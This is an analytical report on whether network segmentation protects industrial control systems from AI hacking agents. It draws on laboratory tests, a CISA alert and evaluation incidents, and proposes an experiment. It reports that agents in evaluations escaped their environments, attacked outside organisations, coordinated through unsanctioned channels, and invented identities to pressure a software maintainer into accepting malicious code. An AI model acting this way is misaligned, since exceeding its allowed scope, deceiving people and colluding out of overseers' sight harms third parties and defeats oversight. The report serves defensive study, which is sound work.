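Attackers may have to wait some time for models this capable that lack safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these figures don't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But even a two-year delay would be short compared with the working life of most OT equipment.

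In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. For example, an old PLC's protection can weaken even when nothing in the plant changes.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has tested agents on physical industrial equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and got from a compromise at the perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026) reports in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* that the models also manipulated equipment within that time, so the two accounts differ on what the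 16 minutes covers.

The laboratory's isolation kept the test away from other people's networks, but it doesn't show how the laboratory's own network was divided, and the meaning of the 16 minutes depends on that. In the flat version of the example plant, an office machine can connect directly to every PLC, so a fast result would show only that the agent could find one. In the version with divided OT, the agent would first have had to take over the jump host and then an engineering workstation, so a 16-minute result would be much more worrying.

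Townsend reports that the models "adapted when blocked". The obstacle could have been a firewall, a login page or a controller that rejected a badly formed command. The models met every objective, so no obstacle kept them from their target. But if the obstacle was a rejected command, the result is evidence about the agents' skill with industrial protocols, not about how well network boundaries contain them.

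The time is alarming even without those details. The staffed control room in the earlier example needed 17 minutes to disconnect the link, so it would be too late against an agent that always took 16 minutes.

If the average were 16 minutes, with a constant chance of a crossing in each minute, the staffed control room would finish responding before the crossing about 35% of the time, compared with 57% when the average was 30 minutes. The automatic cut would still finish before the crossing about 83% of the time. A single laboratory time is weak evidence for an average, and the control room's response times were invented, but the comparison shows that people may have little time to respond.

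Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. ExecutiveBiz reports that, alongside an earlier report on AI attackers, the firm launched Vellox Labs Guile, which plants false cues in a network to lure attackers' agents away from important systems. The firm also called for enforceable deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to show that they are ready for AI attacks. Success in all eight scenarios supports the case for both the product and the deadlines, so an independent repeat with published firewall rules would be valuable.

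That earlier report, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covers attacks on IT networks. It says a leading model could carry out a whole attack on a real network by itself, from reconnaissance to the final objective, typically control of the domain. A domain is the group of accounts and computers that a directory manages, so if a plant shares the office directory, the agent would also control OT accounts.

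### Agentic tools in real intrusions

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, describes attackers' use of these frameworks outside laboratories. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA names five, including ARTEX and PentAGI. By November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations in the United States.

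CISA finds that the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more varied paths, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. The agency does not say how many incidents there were or whether any reached a control system, and an intrusion at a water company may involve only its email.

Old firewall exceptions and forgotten modems were always weaknesses in segmentation, but owners could sometimes rely on nobody finding them. That is less safe when an intruder can try many more paths with little extra effort.

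The alert still advises organisations to divide their networks with physical or logical boundaries to limit the damage from a compromise, and to give public-facing appliances access only to the internal resources they need. In the example plant, a VPN gateway for contractors would need to reach only the jump host. An agent that exploited a flaw in the gateway would then have one machine to attack next, instead of a whole office network.

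CISA also recommends watching for large bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. An agent's speed can reveal it, but an attacker can tell the agent to work slowly, and an alarm based only on volume would then miss it.

The specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) mostly agree with CISA. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the security vendor Finite State, expects AI to increase the volume and pace of routine attacks. He says much of what has happened in OT required nothing particularly novel. The Monterrey intrusion, which involved password guessing, fits this description.

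Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says attackers used to have little reason to study some industrial systems because there may be only a dozen copies in the world. He thinks it can now be worthwhile to develop an attack for a single target and throw it away afterwards, because the work might take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

That price comes from a remark, not a measurement, and Forescout's exploit for the WAGO controller cost far more. But costs are probably falling, which weakens the argument that rare equipment can stay on a shared network because few people understand it.

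### Boundaries that nobody told agents to cross

In the intrusions that CISA describes, people set out to break in, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to stay inside a test. Booz Allen briefly reports that a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Mobile Europe, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude hacked three organisations during an evaluation.

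AISI had its own incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

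Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These rates apply to an unusual set-up in which AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated the exercise from AISI's other systems, so the incident doesn't show whether the sandbox would have held.

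The agents crossed the limits of their task. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led an agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence. The agents kept looking for ways to finish the task, and the network did not block their attempts.

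A maintenance agent in a plant could reason the same way if it had a difficult repair and an open connection to another cell. AISI's remedy was largely network design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work in October.

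Agents also found ways to cooperate without a direct connection. One of AISI's agents posted public instructions on the developer platform GitHub for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents followed them. In the example plant, agents for different cells might do the same through a shared ticket system, even if the firewall blocked all traffic between the cells. To keep two agents apart, the owner therefore has to check which files, tickets and databases both can write to.

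The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Because detection took up to three days, faster disconnection alone would have helped very little.

### Familiar weaknesses or a flaw in every boundary

This evidence seems to allow two quite different conclusions. If agents succeed by using familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, missing patches and careless firewall rules, segmentation should work against them much as it works against people. An owner who fixed those weaknesses and removed unneeded connections would leave an agent with little to use, however fast it was. CISA's alert supports this view, as does the case of the Monterrey utility, where one hard-to-guess password was enough protection.

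However, easy methods still work in real attacks, and attackers have no reason to spend money on a new exploit while many devices accept the manufacturer's password. If owners removed those passwords, some attackers would give up and others would give their agents harder tasks. CISA's observation that techniques have not changed is therefore good evidence about attacks in 2026, but weaker evidence about what agents would do against a well-defended plant.

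The other conclusion is that a capable agent will find the flaw in any boundary. Zero Energy is the best evidence for this, since two models repeatedly got through a hardened network that had no planted route. Booz Allen's account of new vulnerabilities in the July break-in also supports it. Firewalls and jump hosts are computers that run complicated software, so it would be rash to assume that either is free of undiscovered flaws.

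But "any boundary" covers arrangements that fail in very different ways. An agent has to send traffic to a firewall to exploit a flaw in it, and greater skill at finding software flaws makes that easier. However skilled it is, an agent in the DMZ can't send anything into the plant through an outward-pointing data diode or over a cable that somebody has removed.

An agent with no network connection to its target might still reach it by persuading a person to help. AISI's agents sent strangers files and messages meant to make them run malicious code. In a plant, the equivalent would be a convincing email asking an engineer to carry a file on a memory stick to an isolated workstation. Staff who check every file before it enters OT are part of the OT boundary.

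The evidence therefore favours the pessimistic view for boundaries that depend on software and passwords, at least over the life of a plant's equipment, and the optimistic view where there is no connection at all. It is less clear how long a good software boundary can delay an agent. A firewall that holds one back for a day may be enough if someone is monitoring the network, but nearly useless otherwise.

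No published study appears to have tested segmentation by running the same agent on flat and segmented versions of one plant. Cooling Tower and The Last Ones are different networks with different tasks, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of a firewall. In PLCBench, every agent was given a PLC it could reach. Le and Stadler used a segmented plant, but their intruder was scripted and they were testing the defender.

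A suitable experiment could be fairly small. Researchers could build three versions of the example plant with the same machines and process, and start the agent on the HMI in cell D each time. Its goal would be to change a value on a PLC in cell A.

| Version | Boundary between the cells | Known weaknesses in the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | None | – |
| Segmented, badly maintained | Firewall | Default password and a missing patch |
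| Segmented, well maintained | Firewall | None that the researchers can find |

If agents depend on familiar weaknesses, they should cross the badly maintained boundary often and the well-maintained one rarely. If they can find a flaw in any firewall, the two success rates should be similar. The flat version would show how often the agent can change the value with no boundary in the way, so researchers don't mistake the agent's trouble with the PLC for successful segmentation.

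Ten runs of each version would be too few, because even if all ten failed at the well-maintained boundary, the true success rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. If all 30 of 30 runs failed, that upper limit would fall to 12%. Thirty runs of each version would make 90 in total, fewer than the 240 in PLCBench. The researchers could then repeat the runs with staff who watch the alerts and can disconnect cell D, to measure how much of the boundary's value comes from giving staff time to act.
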